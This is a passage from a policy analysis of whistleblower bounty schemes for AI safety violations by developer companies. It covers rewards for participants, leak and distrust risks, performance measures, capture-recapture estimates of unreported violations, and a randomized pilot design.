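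Successful deals to buy silence are secret, so nobody can count them. The nearest evidence comes from Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), who found a link between stock options and silence at companies accused of misreporting. According to Fortune (2017), the study covered 663 companies, and those that no insider reported had granted 78% more options than those that whistleblowers exposed. However, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, a published reply, calls the evidence largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects. Options are also an ordinary form of pay at technology companies, so a regulator could not treat a large grant to an AI engineer as a sign of bribery.

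### Paying people who took part

People who took part in a violation often have the best evidence, as the ship cases showed, but paying them can look like a reward for breaking the law. It could also lead someone to start a violation to report it.

US programmes handle claims from people involved in the wrongdoing mainly by separating participants from organisers. *A Fresh Look at Whistleblower Rewards* (Nyreröd and Spagnolo, 2021) explains that taking part does not usually disqualify someone, but those who "planned and initiated" the wrongdoing can lose some or all of the award. The SEC and the False Claims Act also exclude people convicted of a related crime. The IRS does not, and it paid $104 million to Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker who had gone to prison for his part in the tax evasion he reported.

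Laboratory experiments on cartels generally support paying participants to report. In one that Buccirossi and colleagues describe, amnesty for the first member to confess led to fewer cartels, but the surviving ones charged higher prices. Adding a reward produced very high reporting rates and made the cartels increasingly unstable. In an earlier experiment, rewards also led to the most reporting but did not lower prices. This is modest support, because students playing a pricing game for small sums are in a very different situation from engineers hiding a test result.

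The scheme should probably pay a junior engineer who altered a record on a manager's orders, but reduce the award depending on how much choice the engineer had. The manager who gave the order should get no award, but could get a lighter personal penalty for confessing. Any bonus the engineer earned because the model came out on time should come off the award.

Defence lawyers will argue that a paid participant has a reason to lie. To avoid this in cartel cases, Nyreröd and Spagnolo suggest paying the first person to report, offering the second only leniency, and having the second testify in court. This would work for an AI violation only if a second participant had something to fear, such as a personal penalty for signing a false record.

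### Leaks, missing notes and distrust

A bounty might encourage staff to copy confidential material as proof. A leaked test plan could help a competitor, and leaked model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) could let anyone run a dangerous model without safeguards. No evidence seems to exist of an award programme causing such a leak, but no programme has yet paid for AI safety reports. The scheme should refuse weights and deny an award to anyone who takes them without need. Inspection powers would reduce the need for staff to copy records. The regulator should also keep as little technical material as possible, because its systems would attract hackers.

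Employees may also stop writing down their concerns if any message could become evidence. This would make violations harder to prove and safety work worse, since an evaluator who notices something strange in a test needs to tell colleagues. The evidence for this effect is mostly theoretical. Requiring a signed record for every test would limit the damage, because a missing record would itself be a violation. The law should also state that a written concern is not an admission of guilt. A company that dealt with 50 concerns raised by its staff should be in a better position than one with no concerns on file.

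The effect on trust within safety teams is harder to predict. Buccirossi and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that rewards could affect cooperation, innovation and staff turnover. In De Mot's model, an employer may choose a less productive applicant who seems less likely to report. An AI company might, for instance, avoid hiring people who had signed open letters about safety. Dey and colleagues found that larger rewards did not reduce the share of whistleblowers who went to their employer before suing. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is little evidence of whether colleagues still spoke freely to each other.

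Extinction Bounties also warns that large fines for poorly defined violations could discourage useful research, including safety research. A team might avoid testing a model for dangerous abilities if a bad result could lead to a claim. A bounty should therefore pay if the company hid the result or released the model without taking the steps the law required, but never just because the company found a dangerous ability.

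### Measuring whether the scheme works

A rise in reports could mean that companies are committing more violations, that insiders are reporting a larger share of them, or that more people are sending in nonsense, and a fall is just as ambiguous. Ganz and Koch recommend that agencies publish anonymised figures on the cases they receive, their outcomes and how long they take. Because there are so few AI developers, a regulator might have to combine several years of figures to avoid exposing someone.

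Five measures would be more useful than the number of reports, though each can mislead:

| Measure | Good sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decided claims confirmed | Stays high as claims increase | Reviewers can raise it by rejecting every difficult claim |
| Time from violation to report | Falls, with more reports before release | May rise at first, as old violations come to light |
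| Time from report to decision | Short enough to act before more harm | Reviewers can shorten it by deciding carelessly |
| Share first raised inside the company | Holds steady | May fall because internal channels are unsafe, not because of the award |
| Retaliation complaints per claimant | Falls | May rise because people trust the complaints process more |

Fraud cases provide rough benchmarks for two of them. In an earlier version of their study, Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) found that 50% of False Claims Act whistleblowers had reported internally before going to the government. A smaller study by the National Whistleblower Center put the figure at almost 90%, so the benchmark depends heavily on the sample. In the 2021 version of the first study, only 21% of employee whistleblowers described no retaliation, and more than a third said their employer had fired them. These retaliation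 figures come from the whistleblowers' own lawsuits, which may overstate it. Even so, an AI scheme would be failing its claimants if a third of them lost their jobs.

The regulator could also test its reviewers by mixing 100 invented case files into their normal work, half describing a violation and half making a false claim. If the reviewers accepted 40 of the 50 true claims, their estimated acceptance rate for true claims would be 80%, as in the earlier example. To estimate a false-acceptance rate as low as 1% or 5%, the regulator would need several hundred false claims, since 50 might produce only one or two mistakes.

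### Estimating the violations that nobody reported

Comparing two reporting channels can give a rough estimate of how many violations both missed. Ecologists count fish the same way, by marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch have marks.

Suppose that internal reports reveal 20 violations in a year, external reports reveal 12, and 6 of these are the same. Internal reporting found 6 of the 12 violations in the external group, or half. If it also found half of all violations, the total is 40:

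20 × 12 ÷ 6 = 40

The two channels together found 20 + 12 − 6 = 26 different violations, so they missed an estimated 14. The result is very sensitive to the overlap:

| Found by both channels | Different violations found | Estimated total | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29 | 80 | 51 |
| 4 | 28 | 60 | 32 |
| 6 | 26 | 40 | 14 |
| 8 | 24 | 30 | 6 |
| 10 | 22 | 24 | 2 |

With numbers this small, chance could easily change the overlap from 6 to 4 or 8. The method also assumes that the channels are independent, meaning that an internal report of a violation makes an external report of it neither more nor less likely. This is probably false, because obvious violations are more likely to appear in both channels, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. In the extreme case, if a few loyal managers had hidden another 30 violations from everyone, the figures would still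 be 20, 12 and 6, and the estimate would still be 40 when the true total was 70.

The estimate can also be too high. If the company fixes a problem after an internal report, the employee has less reason to tell the regulator, which reduces the overlap. An award rule that protects an insider's place after an internal report encourages people to use both channels, so introducing one could lower the estimated number of missed violations even if nothing else changed.

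Random inspections avoid most of these problems, because the regulator chooses what to check without relying on anyone's decision to report. Suppose the law required 500 tests in a year, and inspectors picked 50 at random and found that companies had skipped 4. The regulator could then estimate that companies skipped about 40 in total. That estimate could be far off by chance, and inspectors could miss a well-forged record. Inspections can also help the regulator interpret a year without claims. If inspectors find almost no skipped tests, the companies are probably complying, but if they find several that nobody reported, the bounty isn't working.

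### A pilot that could show an effect

A pilot needs a comparison group. If a regulator only counted skipped tests before and after introducing a bounty, it could not separate the bounty's effect from that of a new law or a well-publicised accident. Dey and colleagues had a comparison group because court rulings differed, and an AI regulator could create similar differences on purpose.

In an invented example with 12 developers:

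1. For a year before the bounty starts, the regulator inspects 50 randomly chosen test records at each company.
2. It then draws lots to choose six companies whose staff can claim awards immediately. Staff at the other six can claim them two years later.
3. All 12 companies have the same rules, fines and protection against retaliation, and the inspections continue.
4. The regulator surveys staff anonymously each year, asking whether they know how to make a claim, whether they would make one, and whether they still write down their concerns.
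5. Before it sees any results, it publishes the measures it will use and the results that would lead it to change or end the scheme.

Each group would have 300 inspected records a year. Suppose inspectors found 30 skipped tests in the group without a bounty and 15 in the group with one. If the bounty had no effect and each record were independent, a difference that large would occur about 2% of the time. But the records are not independent, because one careless manager could skip every test at a company. The evidence would therefore be weaker than the 2% figure implies. Comparing each company with its own first-year results would help.

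The pilot could detect a large effect but would probably miss a small one. Dey and colleagues detected a 6.9% increase using data on more than 5,000 lawsuits. If an AI regulator normally received 12 external reports a year, a 6.9% increase would be less than one extra report. A pilot that found no difference would therefore not prove that bounties had no effect.

Legislators may also refuse to give staff at one company a right that staff at another lack. The regulator could instead introduce awards for one type of violation at a time, across all companies. Awards for skipped tests might start in the first year and awards for false incident reports in the third, while the regulator inspects for both throughout. This would be fairer but less informative, since an engineer who reported a skipped test might also mention a false incident report, and managers who feared one kind of claim might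 become more careful about both.
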